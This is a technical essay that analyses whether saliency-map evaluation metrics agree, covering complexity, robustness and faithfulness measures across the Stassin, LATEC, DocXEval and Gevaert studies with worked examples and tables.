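Some of these metrics are redundant. In a study of convolutional networks, Stassin and colleagues found that Sparseness and Complexity passed the 0.9 threshold for redundancy, as did Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity. There is a mathematical reason for the metrics in each pair to agree, so the result should hold in many other settings. The remaining metrics in the two families are less predictable because their rankings depend on choices such as a cut-off or an amount of noise.

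### Why the Gini index and entropy agree

Sparseness is the Gini index of a map, and Complexity is its entropy. Out of 66 pairs of methods, the two metrics ranked one pair differently for ResNet-50 on ImageNet (Kendall's tau = 0.97), none for VGG-16 on ImageNet (1.0), and two for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 (0.94).

The formulas look quite different, but both depend on how much of the total importance the top features hold. Let $T_k$ be the share of the total that belongs to the $k$ highest-scoring features. The Gini index is an average of these shares, shifted and rescaled:

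$$G=\frac{2}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}T_k-\frac{D+1}{D},$$

where $D$ is the number of features. For the map $(0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$ the shares are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which add up to 3, so $G = 1.5 - 1.25 = 0.25$. If one map's top-$k$ share is at least as high as another's at every cut-off $k$, its Gini index can't be lower.

The same rule holds for entropy. Suppose one feature has a share $p$ of the importance and another has a smaller share $q$. Moving a little importance from the second to the first changes the entropy at the rate $\ln q-\ln p$, which is negative. By a standard result about inequality, if one map is at least as concentrated as another at every cut-off, a series of such transfers turns the less concentrated map into the more concentrated one. Each transfer lowers the entropy, so the more concentrated map must also score better on Complexity.

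The two metrics can therefore disagree only when one map is ahead at some cut-offs and behind at others. Here is a case where they do:

| Measure | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0.76, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08) | More concise map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top feature | 0.50 | 0.76 | second |
| Share of the top two features | 1.00 | 0.84 | first |
| Sparseness (Gini index) | 0.50 | 0.51 | second |
| Complexity (entropy, nats) | 0.69 | 0.81 | first |
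| Effective Complexity, threshold 0.05 | 2 | 4 | first |
| Effective Complexity, threshold 0.10 | 2 | 1 | second |

Entropy heavily penalizes long tails of small scores. The three small features in the second map hold only 24% of the importance but account for about three quarters of its entropy. The Gini index gives more weight to the one dominant feature. Both results are reasonable, since "concise" could mean either having a short tail or having a dominant feature.

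Such crossings were evidently rare among the average scores in the convolutional-network study, probably partly because it included different kinds of methods. Gradient methods produce sparse maps and class-activation methods produce broad blobs, and a very sparse map is usually ahead of a blob at every cut-off. Maps from class-activation methods are more similar in concentration, so I'd expect more crossings and a lower tau if only those methods were compared.

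### Effective Complexity depends on its threshold

Effective Complexity, which counts the features that score above a threshold, did not pass the 0.9 mark with either Sparseness or Complexity in the same study. One reason, shown in the table, is that its ranking of the two maps reverses when the threshold moves from 0.05 to 0.10, while Sparseness and Complexity have no threshold.

Changing the scale of the maps can change their ranking, just as changing the threshold can. Rescaling both maps in the table so that their highest score is 1 gives $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and roughly $(1, 0.105, 0.105, 0.105)$. At a threshold of 0.10, the counts are now 2 and 4, so the first map ranks first, although it ranked second at the same threshold before rescaling. An evaluator who applies one threshold to maps on different scales is therefore partly measuring how large each method's scores are.

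This suggests that Effective Complexity should agree better with the other two when every map has the same scale, and the LATEC benchmark supports that. Klein and colleagues normalised each map before scoring it and used a threshold of 0.01 for images. On images, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) each received the same rank from all three complexity metrics. For the other 13 methods, the standard deviation of the three ranks was at most 1.7 places.

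Klein and colleagues warn that the threshold can still have a large effect after normalisation, and recommend tuning it for each dataset. Normalisation fixes the highest score, but the distribution of the lower scores can still vary.

In their results for 3D medical volumes, a method's ranks on the three complexity metrics were close within a single dataset and network architecture, with an average standard deviation of only about half a place. Surprisingly, the overall rankings differed much more. The method that multiplies input by gradient came second on two metrics and 12th on the third, and raw attention came second on one metric and 11th and 12th on the others.

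The likely cause is that Klein and colleagues averaged each metric's scores over datasets and architectures before producing the overall ranking. If one metric's scores are widely spread on the first dataset and another's are widely spread on the second, different datasets will dominate the two averages. Metrics that agree on every dataset separately can then disagree about the overall order.

### The missing agreement on vision transformers

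In the later study of a vision transformer, Sparseness and Complexity no longer agreed when scores were averaged for each method, and Effective Complexity agreed with neither. Across individual images, however, Stassin and colleagues found that all three metrics agreed for the three gradient methods and the three class-activation methods.

Sampling noise is a poor explanation for this, because Sparseness separates methods clearly. In a comparison of RISE with a method by Chefer and colleagues, the same method had the better Sparseness score on 98% of the images. Averages over 2,000 images should be even more stable.

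Differences in scale are a better explanation for SmoothGrad's first place. If each map had been scaled to a maximum of 1, its top pixel would have passed any threshold below 1, and SmoothGrad's average Effective Complexity could not have been zero. So at least this metric seems to have been computed on maps at their original scales, and SmoothGrad probably came first because the values in its maps were small.

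Complexity should not depend on the scale of the scores, because it first converts them into shares of the total. But the formula printed in the vision-transformer study omits that step and applies $-\sum a_i\log a_i$ to the scores themselves. Under that formula, the map $(0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$ has a complexity of 1.28, which falls to 0.36 when every score is divided by ten. The Gini index is 0.25 in both cases.

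The pattern in the results makes sense if the code applied the printed formula to unnormalised maps. Different methods produce scores of very different sizes, so comparing method averages would mix scale with concentration. Maps from a single method are more likely to have similar scales, so differences in concentration between images could still show up.

Unnormalised maps look like a more likely cause than transformer maps having concentration curves that really do cross. Attention maps may have such curves if they combine a strong peak with a faint background, as in the second map in the table. But the LATEC results include three attention methods on a vision transformer, and the three complexity metrics' rankings of those methods differed by only a few places on images. Normalising the maps and scoring them again would test which explanation is right.

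### The random map's first place

Another odd result in the same study is that a map of random noise ranked first on Complexity, meaning it was supposedly the most concise. Scale does not explain this. The study attributes it to random maps varying a lot in conciseness, but they should hardly vary at all.

The random maps assigned each pixel a score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has $D = 50{,}176$ pixels, so the highest possible entropy is $\ln D \approx 10.82$ nats. The expected entropy of a uniform random map is about $\ln D - 0.19$, or 10.63 nats, and with so many pixels it would vary by only around 0.001 nats between images. A random map is therefore reliably close to the maximum complexity, and a real method would do worse only if its maps were even flatter than noise.

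Using the printed formula without normalisation leads to the same conclusion. A random pixel contributes 0.25 on average, for a total of about 12,500. A map with scores between 0 and 1 would need many pixels with scores between roughly 0.12 and 0.70 to exceed that. Small raw gradients contribute far less (a pixel with a score of 0.001 adds only 0.007), so leaving the maps unnormalised would make most gradient methods look *more* concise than noise.

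The simplest explanation is that the ranking was reversed, so that high entropy counted as good. The article also gives conflicting directions for Sparseness, which makes such a mistake plausible. But reversing one metric turns strong agreement into strong disagreement, with a tau near −1, whereas the authors describe the metrics as generally uncorrelated. A reversed ranking could therefore explain the random map but not the missing agreement, so there may well be two separate problems.

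For these reasons, I would not treat the vision-transformer result as good evidence that Sparseness and Complexity measure different things.

### Weaker agreement on documents

The DocXEval results are harder to dismiss. In DocXEval, Saifullah and colleagues compared complexity metrics on models that read documents. They found Spearman correlations of about 0.54 to 0.66 among Sparseness, entropy and a third metric that is also computed from the saliency map alone. If the scores are roughly normal, these values correspond to a Kendall's tau of about 0.38 to 0.47. Any two of the metrics would then put only 69% to 74% of pairs in the same order, which would make them far from redundant.

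Two features of the benchmark could weaken the correlation. First, most of the methods were statistically indistinguishable on Sparseness, even where their average ranks were far apart. If small or inconsistent differences decide the order, two metrics can rank the methods differently even when their results don't conflict in any substantial way.

The way the maps are prepared may also affect how well the metrics agree. Saifullah and colleagues summed the scores within each word or image patch, which removes some of the large differences in concentration that make the Gini index and entropy agree so easily on ordinary images. When the resulting maps are similarly concentrated, agreement depends more on the details of the tail.

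DocXEval also reports that Effective Complexity was only very weakly correlated with Sparseness and entropy, and not correlated with the third metric. Its version of Effective Complexity removes features in order of importance and queries the model, so it uses information that the other complexity metrics don't. The result is therefore not a fair test of the version that counts scores above a threshold.

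### Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity

Stassin and colleagues found a tau between Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity of 0.91 for ResNet-50 and 1.0 for VGG-16 on ImageNet, and 0.88 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For the vision transformer, these were the only two metrics of any kind that converged in the method averages. The methods also ranked similarly on both metrics in DocXEval.

This is what one would expect when the evaluator calculates a maximum and a mean from a handful of similar numbers. Write the maximum for each method as its mean times a ratio $\rho$:

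$$\text{Max}=\rho\cdot\text{Avg},\qquad 1\le\rho\le n,$$

where $n$ is the number of noisy copies of the input. If all the copies change the map by similar amounts, $\rho$ is close to 1. More generally, if $\rho$ is about the same for every method, the two metrics rank the methods identically. They can disagree about two methods only when the methods' ratios differ by a larger factor than their means.

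For Avg-Sensitivity and Max-Sensitivity to rank two methods differently, one method must be usually stable but occasionally jump. Suppose method A's map changes by 1 unit for each of ten noisy copies of an input, while method B's map changes by 0.5 for nine copies and by 4 for the last. A's mean and maximum are both 1, while B's mean is 0.85 and its maximum is 4, so B scores better on Avg-Sensitivity and A scores better on Max-Sensitivity.

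How closely Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity agree may depend on the number of samples. If a method's map jumps at one in every hundred nearby inputs, ten samples will include a jump only about 10% of the time, and a hundred samples about 63% of the time. As the number of samples grows, the expected mean (Avg-Sensitivity) stays the same, but the expected maximum (Max-Sensitivity) rises. Stassin and colleagues used ten samples on the convolutional networks, so their result shows that the two metrics are nearly interchangeable at that number. With hundreds of samples, Max-Sensitivity might start to separate methods that have similar Avg-Sensitivity scores.

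Max-Sensitivity is therefore the better choice for someone worried about rare, large failures. Stassin and colleagues suggest Avg-Sensitivity to users who care about outliers, but this seems to be a slip, since an average dilutes them. There is also little reason to run the two metrics separately, because almost all the computation goes into producing maps for the noisy inputs, and one set of maps is enough to calculate both.

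### Does the Local Lipschitz Estimate belong with them?

The evidence conflicts on whether the robustness metrics are redundant. Klein and colleagues found that the Local Lipschitz Estimate and Max-Sensitivity rank explanation methods similarly, but Stassin and colleagues found markedly different rankings in their study of vision transformers. In that study, the class-activation methods did best on the Local Lipschitz Estimate and worst on both sensitivity metrics. One of the methods by Chefer and colleagues was second from the bottom on the Local Lipschitz Estimate and second from the top on both sensitivity metrics.

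In theory, the two metrics should agree when the evaluator adds random noise to an image. The Local Lipschitz Estimate divides the change in the map by the size of the change in the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If the evaluator adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of them, the total length of the noise is about $388\sigma$, and it varies by only around 0.2% from one draw to the next. So the metric divides every change by nearly the same number:

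$$\text{Local Lipschitz}\approx\frac{\text{Max-Sensitivity}}{388\,\sigma}.$$

The very small steps that could make the two metrics differ almost never occur in practice. If both metrics used the same maps and the same noise, they would produce almost the same ranking, so their disagreement needs explaining.

One possible cause is the amount of noise. Suppose method A's map changes by 1 unit under any amount of noise, while method B's map changes by ten times the noise's standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.01, A changes by 1 and B by 0.1, so B looks more robust. With a standard deviation of 0.2, A still changes by 1 but B changes by 2, so A looks more robust. Two metrics that use different amounts of noise could therefore rank the methods in opposite orders.

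Stassin and colleagues kept the default settings for each metric, so the two metrics may have used different amounts of noise. That difference would also explain the Sobel filter's split result on convolutional networks. Much like method B, an edge filter changes its output only slightly when a small amount of noise is added, so it would do well on the Local Lipschitz Estimate if that metric used much less noise than the other.

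In LATEC, the noise settings for the two metrics were closer. For ImageNet and the satellite photographs, the Local Lipschitz Estimate used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise for Max-Sensitivity stayed within a radius of 0.2, which means a standard deviation of about 0.115 if the noise is uniform. The third image dataset, of retinal scans, is an exception because its Local Lipschitz noise had a standard deviation of only 0.0002.

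LATEC's image rankings contain a mild version of the split that Stassin and colleagues found. All three class-activation methods ranked higher on the Local Lipschitz Estimate than on Max-Sensitivity (Grad-CAM, for example, came 8th and 12th), and all three attention methods ranked lower. The mismatch on the retinal scans might explain this, but the published ranking combines all three datasets, so it can't be used to check.

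Normalisation is a less convincing cause of disagreement between the metrics. If a method's scores all become ten times larger, both metrics become ten times larger too. Leaving maps unnormalised can badly distort a robustness ranking by favouring methods with small scores, but it distorts both rankings in the same way. It could make the metrics disagree only if the evaluator normalised the maps for one and not the other.

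So a difference in noise is the best available explanation for the disagreement, and it would be easy to test by calculating both metrics from the same noisy inputs. If the disagreement vanished, the Local Lipschitz Estimate would add nothing to Max-Sensitivity at that noise level. Measuring robustness at two noise levels might still be useful, but that doesn't require two metrics.

### The relative stability metrics form their own group

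LATEC has six robustness metrics: the Local Lipschitz Estimate, Max-Sensitivity, three relative stability metrics and Continuity. Continuity shifts the image sideways, fills the gap with black, and tracks how the explanation varies. The ranks that Klein and colleagues published make it possible to calculate Kendall's tau for pairs of these metrics:

| Pair of metrics | Images (17 methods) | 3D volumes (17 methods) | Point clouds (14 methods) |
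|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz and Max-Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Relative Input and Relative Output Stability | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Relative Input and Relative Representation Stability | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Relative Output and Relative Representation Stability | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Local Lipschitz and Relative Input Stability | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.32 |
| Local Lipschitz and Continuity | −0.15 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

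These values come from overall rankings in which Klein and colleagues combined the datasets and architectures, so they may differ from the values for any single dataset. The broad pattern is still clear. The Local Lipschitz Estimate and Max-Sensitivity give similar rankings, as do the relative stability metrics among themselves, while Continuity's rankings differ from the rest.

The three relative stability metrics agree because they differ only in whether they divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, in the network's internal activations or in its output. For a given image and noisy copy, none of these divisors depends on the explanation method. Switching metrics therefore changes the weight of each noisy copy in the same way for every method. If one method's maps change more than another's at every copy, it will score worse on all three metrics.

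The metrics are less distinct than their names suggest. Relative Output Stability can show which methods respond appropriately to changes in the model's output only if the methods differ in *when* their maps change. If one method's maps change more than another's everywhere, the choice of denominator doesn't affect how the two methods rank.

The relative stability metrics rank some methods very differently from the Local Lipschitz Estimate. On images, Integrated Gradients ranked first on the Local Lipschitz Estimate but 11th on Relative Input Stability. DeepLIFT ranked third and 13th, and LRP sixth and 15th. LATEC's complexity metrics ranked these same three methods as the most concise. Expected Gradients, which all three complexity metrics ranked last, came first on every relative stability metric.

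Relative change probably explains this. If a pixel's score rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the relative change is 100%. A sparse map has many pixels with scores near zero, so slight noise can produce very large relative changes. On images, the tau between a method's average complexity rank and its rank on Relative Input Stability is about −0.46, so concise maps tended to score as unstable.

Anyone who uses Relative Input Stability as *the* robustness score is therefore partly measuring how spread out the maps are. Max-Sensitivity avoids this problem, but it may lead to nearly the opposite conclusion about a method such as DeepLIFT. Some robustness metrics are redundant, but the family as a whole is not.

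### What the complexity metrics all miss

The complexity metrics, by contrast, often agree closely, but Klein and colleagues argue that they are all seriously flawed because they use only the pixels' scores and not their positions. Randomly shuffling a map's pixels doesn't change its Gini index, its entropy or the number of scores above a threshold.

One saliency map of a 224 by 224 image could have 100 equally important pixels scattered across it, while another could have a solid 50 by 50 square of equally important pixels over a dog's face. All other pixels in both maps would be zero.

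| Metric | Better | 100 scattered pixels | One 50 × 50 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness (Gini index) | higher | 0.998 | 0.950 |
| Complexity (entropy, nats) | lower | 4.61 | 7.82 |
| Effective Complexity (features above the threshold) | lower | 100 | 2,500 |

All three metrics score the dust better than the square. Most people would probably find the square much easier to understand, and could describe it in a few words.

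Something similar happened in LATEC, where Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had average complexity ranks of 12 and 14 out of 17 on images, and one of the attention methods averaged nearly 16. But Klein and colleagues thought that maps from these groups of methods looked more localised and less noisy than the others. The top-ranked methods, such as LRP, assign importance to small sets of individual pixels.

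Klein and colleagues suspect that the metrics work better on small images, such as the handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures that researchers used when they first presented them. A single pixel matters more in an image with a thousand pixels than in one with fifty thousand. For larger images, they recommend new metrics or studies with human users.

A tau of 0.97 between Sparseness and Complexity is good evidence that one of them is enough to measure how few pixels hold the importance, but it isn't evidence that either measures how easily a person can understand the map. Both metrics ignore where the pixels are, so they will agree about scattered pixels and a solid square even if both are wrong about how easy each is to understand.

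## Do the faithfulness metrics agree with one another?

Some faithfulness metrics agree with one another, but less consistently than the complexity and robustness metrics that agree most closely. The newest and most favourable evidence of agreement comes from DocXEval, an October 2026 benchmark of models that read documents, in which five faithfulness metrics ranked explanation methods similarly. Studies on photographs found far fewer agreeing pairs, and the study on a vision transformer found almost none.

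### Five metrics that agree on documents

Saifullah and colleagues ranked 13 explanation methods separately for each dataset and model, then calculated Spearman correlations between the metrics across all the rankings. One of the metrics, ABPC, is the area between two deletion curves, one for deleting the most important features first and one for deleting the least important first.

| Metrics | Spearman correlation |
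|---|---|
| AOPC, ABPC, Sufficiency, Faithfulness Estimate and Faithfulness Correlation, with one another | strong |
| Faithfulness Correlation when removing 20%, 40% or 60% of the features | strong |
| Sensitivity-n when removing 20%, 40% or 60% of the features | strong |
| Sensitivity-n with other faithfulness metrics | about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity Correlation with Faithfulness Estimate | weak |
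| Infidelity with any other faithfulness metric | none |
| Monotonicity with any other faithfulness metric | none |

The pattern was largely the same for document classification, word labelling and question answering.

Two metrics can be strongly correlated and still be far from redundant. If the scores are roughly normal, a Spearman correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.6, which means that the two metrics order one in five pairs of methods differently. The correlations for Sensitivity-n correspond to a tau of only 0.35 to 0.47, so the order differs for around 30% of pairs.

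Some of the agreement is also arithmetic. AOPC, ABPC and Sufficiency all come from the same two curves. Let $f_0$ be the model's original output, $M$ its average output as features disappear from the most important to the least, and $L$ its average output when they disappear in the opposite order. Then

$$\text{AOPC}=f_0-M,\qquad \text{Sufficiency}=f_0-L,\qquad \text{ABPC}=L-M=\text{AOPC}-\text{Sufficiency}.$$

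(This Sufficiency is averaged over the whole curve, whereas the original definition uses a single set of features.) Any two of AOPC, Sufficiency and ABPC determine the third. In the four-feature example from the first section, $f_0$ is 10, $M$ is 4 and $L$ is 6, so AOPC is 6, Sufficiency is 4 and ABPC is 2.

Even if AOPC and Sufficiency were independent, ABPC would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.71 with each of them, assuming the two have equal variance and all three metrics are scored in the same direction. The correlation between AOPC and Sufficiency is better evidence of agreement, because AOPC depends on whether the map ranks the right features highest, and Sufficiency on whether it ranks the right ones lowest.

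Faithfulness Estimate and Faithfulness Correlation are also closely related, since both correlate importance scores with drops in output. Both metrics agreed with AOPC as well, which is the most informative result because AOPC uses only the order of the features, not the sizes of their scores.

The correlations for Sensitivity-n are moderate, even though its usual form is the same calculation as Faithfulness Correlation. Saifullah and colleagues instead calculated it as the squared difference between the summed scores and the change in output, averaged over random subsets. Both metrics used 200 subsets of the same sizes, so the gap between them mostly shows how much a ranking can change when the evaluator replaces a correlation with a squared error, which depends on the scale of the map.

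Monotonicity Correlation is a more striking case. In DocXEval, it compares the size of each feature's score with the size of the change in output after removing that feature. Faithfulness Estimate uses nearly the same information. The main differences are that Monotonicity Correlation ignores signs and correlates ranks. Both metrics also put Occlusion and Feature Ablation well ahead of the other methods, as expected, because those two calculate their scores by removing features. The two metrics must therefore disagree a lot about the remaining methods.

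Two metrics can disagree widely just because one compares ranks and the other compares values. Suppose removing one of ten features lowers the output by 10, and removing the others lowers it by 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.09. A saliency map gives the first feature the right score but reverses the scores of the other nine. Its Pearson correlation with the drops in output is above 0.999, while its Spearman correlation is −0.45. A document has hundreds of words and image patches, many of which probably have almost no effect on the output, so their order can dominate a rank correlation.

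### Infidelity and Monotonicity

Saifullah and colleagues judged Infidelity and Monotonicity unsuitable for evaluating explanations in their setting. Neither metric correlated positively with any other faithfulness metric, and on both, all or nearly all of the 13 explanation methods were statistically indistinguishable.

Monotonicity failed because its yes-or-no scoring gave most maps a 0. The evaluator adds features in steps of 1%, and a single dip in the output results in a 0. If each of the hundred steps independently had a 5% chance of a dip, a map would score 1 only 0.6% of the time.

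The Infidelity result is more surprising. Shanklin and colleagues group Infidelity with Faithfulness Correlation because under both metrics, importance scores should predict or track changes in the output. Yet in DocXEval, Infidelity gave nearly identical scores to every method except the two based on attention, which scored close to each other.

The version of Infidelity used probably matters here. Saifullah and colleagues replaced the entire input with a baseline plus a small amount of random noise. Because all features change at once, the metric mainly measures whether the scores add up to the total change in output. It provides little information about whether the right features have high scores.

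The four-feature model makes this easy to check. The table uses a baseline of zero and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Map | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Infidelity with a noisy baseline (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 2, 1), correct | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 3, 4), reversed | −1 | 0.2 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), correct order but a tenth of the scale | 1 | 81.2 |

The reversed map does almost as well as the correct one because its scores also add up to 10. The third map does very badly even though it has the features in the right order. One should therefore expect little correlation between this version of Infidelity and AOPC or Faithfulness Estimate.

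The DocXEval result therefore counts against the noisy-baseline version more than against Infidelity in general. Gevaert and colleagues tested that version and another that removes square patches of an image. They also multiplied each map by the constant that best fits the output changes, which deals with the problem of scale. Infidelity still had low correlations with the other metrics, although these correlations were measured across images rather than methods.

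### When Insertion and Deletion are the same metric

One pair of faithfulness metrics is exactly redundant. Suppose an image has $d$ pixels. Inserting the $k$ most important pixels into a blank image produces the same picture as deleting the $d-k$ least important pixels from the original:

$$x_{\text{top } k \text{ inserted}} = x_{\text{bottom } d-k \text{ deleted}}.$$

Inserting the most relevant features gives the model the same input as deleting all the others, so its output must be the same, however strongly its features interact. The full Insertion curve is therefore the least-relevant-first Deletion curve read backwards. In the four-feature example, Insertion gives 0, 4, 7, 9, 10, and least-relevant-first Deletion gives 10, 9, 7, 4, 0.

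The usual Deletion metric removes the *most* important features first. It uses different inputs from Insertion, so the identity doesn't make the standard pair redundant. But calculating both metrics in both orders produces four curves, only two of which are distinct.

Gevaert and colleagues state the identity for their own versions of the metrics, which average the output after each step and leave out the starting point. Strictly, this omission makes the two averages differ by $(f(x)-f(b))/d$, where $b$ is the blank image. The difference is tiny for a large image and the same for every explanation method, so it can't change their ranking.

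Insertion and least-relevant-first Deletion are equivalent only if the evaluator follows both curves to the end. Gevaert and colleagues stopped Deletion after 15% of the pixels to limit how unnatural the images became. With the same cap on Insertion, least-relevant-first Deletion covers images missing 0% to 15% of their pixels, while Insertion covers images missing 85% to 100%, so the two metrics have no images in common.

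The truncated metrics can then rank two maps in opposite orders. In the table, map P orders the features of the four-feature model as $x_1, x_2, x_4, x_3$, and map Q orders them as $x_2, x_1, x_3, x_4$. Higher scores are better on every metric.

| Measure | P | Q | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output after inserting the top feature | 4 | 3 | P |
| Output after deleting the bottom feature | 8 | 9 | Q |
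| Area under the full Insertion curve | 6 | 6 | tie |
| Area under the full least-relevant-first Deletion curve | 6 | 6 | tie |

P has the better top feature and Q has the better bottom one. The full curves reflect both differences, but each truncated curve reflects only one.

The identity also fails if the evaluator uses different baseline values for the two metrics, such as a blurred image for Insertion and black pixels for Deletion. With random baselines, it fails unless both curves use the same random values. Before dropping one of the metrics, an evaluator should check that both use the same steps and baseline.

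### Most relevant first against least relevant first

Metrics that delete features can start with either the most relevant or the least relevant ones. Gevaert and colleagues found strong negative correlations between these two versions of the same metrics, although the two orders produce different images and so are not redundant by definition. They concluded that the two versions contain largely redundant information and suggested that future benchmarks could save computing time by using only one order.

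The negative sign is hard to interpret because Gevaert and colleagues do not report whether they first flipped the scores so that higher always meant better. A small area is good for one order and a large area is good for the other, so a negative correlation between the raw areas would mean that the metrics agree on which maps are good. If they did flip the scores, a negative correlation would mean that the metrics disagree.

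The correlation was calculated across images for each explanation method and then averaged over the methods, so differences in the images' starting outputs can affect it. Suppose one image has a starting output of 20 and another has 10. Removing important pixels lowers the average output by a fifth, to 16 and 8, and removing unimportant ones lowers it by a twentieth, to 19 and 9.5. The saliency maps are equally good in relative terms, but the first image has a larger area under the curve on both metrics because its output started higher.

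In this case the raw areas are positively correlated, and the correlation becomes negative after flipping. Gevaert and colleagues used the model's unnormalised outputs and removed at most 15% of the pixels, so the starting output may well account for much of both areas. The strong negative correlation they found could then come largely from differences between images, and it would be weak evidence that either order alone is enough to choose an explanation method.

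DocXEval provides better evidence on that question. Its Sufficiency metric adds features back from most to least important, which by the identity above is equivalent to least-relevant-first Deletion. Sufficiency correlated strongly with AOPC across explanation methods, and the evaluators computed both curves to full removal. So on documents, methods that identified the most important features also tended to identify the least important ones.

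A 2019 study by Tomsett and colleagues is less reassuring. According to Gevaert and colleagues, it shows that the order of removal and the choice of masking value both greatly affect the scores. Until someone repeats the DocXEval comparison on photographs, it is safer to treat the two orders as overlapping but separate tests.

### Fewer agreements on photographs

In their study of convolutional networks, Stassin and colleagues found no pair of faithfulness metrics with a significant correlation in all three settings. Two pairs came closest:

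| Pair | Setting | Kendall's tau | Pairs of methods in opposite orders (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 6 |
| Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate | ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.73 | 9 |
| Pixel Flipping and Selectivity | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 7 |

None of these values reaches the 0.9 threshold for redundancy. The 66 pairs include the three dummy methods, so agreement about fake explanations may have raised the correlations. If the metrics disagreed only on pairs of the nine real methods, tau for those methods alone would be 0.67, 0.50 and 0.61.

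The metrics may still be related without a significant correlation, because with only 12 methods even a tau of 0.5 would not be significant after correction.

The contrast with DocXEval is also smaller than it first appears. Under the normal approximation, the three values in the table correspond to Spearman correlations of about 0.96, 0.90 and 0.94, so these pairs would probably count as strong in DocXEval too. The remaining difference is that the deletion metrics also agreed with the correlation metrics on documents, but no such pair stood out on photographs.

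The two studies removed features in different ways, which may explain some of this. In DocXEval, the metrics in the agreeing group all removed the same words and image patches and used the same baseline values. On ImageNet, Stassin and colleagues removed 224 pixels at a time for Pixel Flipping, regardless of their location, but 14-by-14-pixel squares for Selectivity.

Monotonicity did no better on photographs, even in its percentage form. Its correlation with Pixel Flipping was −0.67 with a white baseline and −0.01 with a uniform one. The sign of the first value depends on whether the Pixel Flipping scores were inverted, but the second is close to zero either way.

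Gevaert and colleagues found mostly low correlations among their metrics on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with similar results on their other five datasets. They used 14 explanation methods and 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. Using the same metric with two different masking procedures gave correlations between 0.54 and 0.92 on ImageNet, so changing the metric usually mattered more than changing how it hides pixels.

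Deletion and IROF were one clear exception. IROF (Iterative Removal of Features) works like Deletion but removes whole segments of the image instead of single pixels. Gevaert and colleagues divided each ImageNet picture into about 100 segments. In a small trial with 64 images, the two metrics correlated so strongly that they kept only IROF. The correlation was even stronger on small images, where a segment contains only a few pixels.

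This fits the result for Pixel Flipping and Selectivity, which also differ mainly in whether they remove pixels or regions. The correlation that Stassin and colleagues highlighted for that pair came from CIFAR-10, where a patch was only two pixels wide. Pixel-based and region-based deletion seem to become more alike as the regions shrink, which makes sense because with one-pixel regions they would be the same metric.

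In 2019, Tomsett and colleagues found that metrics meant to measure the same property often scored individual saliency maps inconsistently. Sarpong and Commey summarise this as a weak correlation "across methods" and add that the best method under one metric is often the worst under another. But Tomsett and colleagues held the method fixed, so their result is weaker evidence about whether AOPC and Faithfulness Estimate would choose the same explanation method.

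### Vision transformers and the LATEC benchmark

Stassin and colleagues found no convergence among the six faithfulness metrics on a vision transformer. The ranking of explanation methods by average score changed from metric to metric. For each method, correlations between metrics across the 2,000 images also showed no consistent agreement.

Some of the lack of agreement may be noise, because the averages on Faithfulness Correlation were close together. The averages on Faithfulness Estimate were more spread out, with a range of 0.279 excluding the random map.

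The study's apparent mistake about the direction of Pixel Flipping can't explain the lack of agreement, since correcting it wouldn't move a correlation away from zero. But the mistake casts doubt on the study's finding that the random map did badly on every faithfulness metric. Under the study's direction for Pixel Flipping, a bad result implies that the random map had a small area, which the standard interpretation would count as good.

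The 11 faithfulness metrics in LATEC disagreed more about some explanation methods than others. In an example from Klein and colleagues, which uses one dataset and one network, the metrics agreed about the rank of LIME, a perturbation method, and all but IROF and Monotonicity Correlation agreed about DeepLIFT SHAP. They disagreed strongly about Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. Correlations between metrics will therefore be higher in a benchmark with many methods like LIME and DeepLIFT SHAP than in one with many like Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients.

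The LATEC metrics appear to form two clusters. Pixel Flipping, Insertion and Deletion rank methods similarly, and so do Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate, while ROAD and Monotonicity Correlation tend to correlate negatively with both groups. The clusters match the two kinds of calculation described in the first section, with the first group removing or restoring features in order and the second matching scores to changes in output. The negative correlations call for some caution, because treating high values of a metric as better when lower values are better would also produce them.

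ROAD also disagrees with other metrics in the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), where ROAD, Insertion, Deletion and ROAR ranked the methods differently. ROAR's disagreement is easy to understand because it removes the most important pixels and retrains the model before measuring its accuracy. The retrained model can use different parts of the image, so ROAR no longer tests an explanation of the original model. Gevaert and colleagues left it out of their benchmark for this reason.

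### Which pairs recur

The table compares the evidence for the main pairs. "Deletion" includes Pixel Flipping and AOPC, which summarise the same kind of curve.

| Pair | Found to agree | Not found to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate | Saifullah and colleagues; Stassin and colleagues on ImageNet | Stassin and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and on a vision transformer |
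| Deletion by pixel and deletion by region | Gevaert and colleagues; Stassin and colleagues on CIFAR-10 | Stassin and colleagues on a vision transformer |
| Deletion and Insertion or curve-based Sufficiency | Saifullah and colleagues | the 2025 review |
| Deletion and Faithfulness Correlation or Estimate | Saifullah and colleagues | Stassin and colleagues on convolutional networks and a vision transformer |
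| Infidelity and any other metric | no study | Saifullah and colleagues; Gevaert and colleagues |
| Monotonicity and any other metric | no study | Saifullah and colleagues; Stassin and colleagues |

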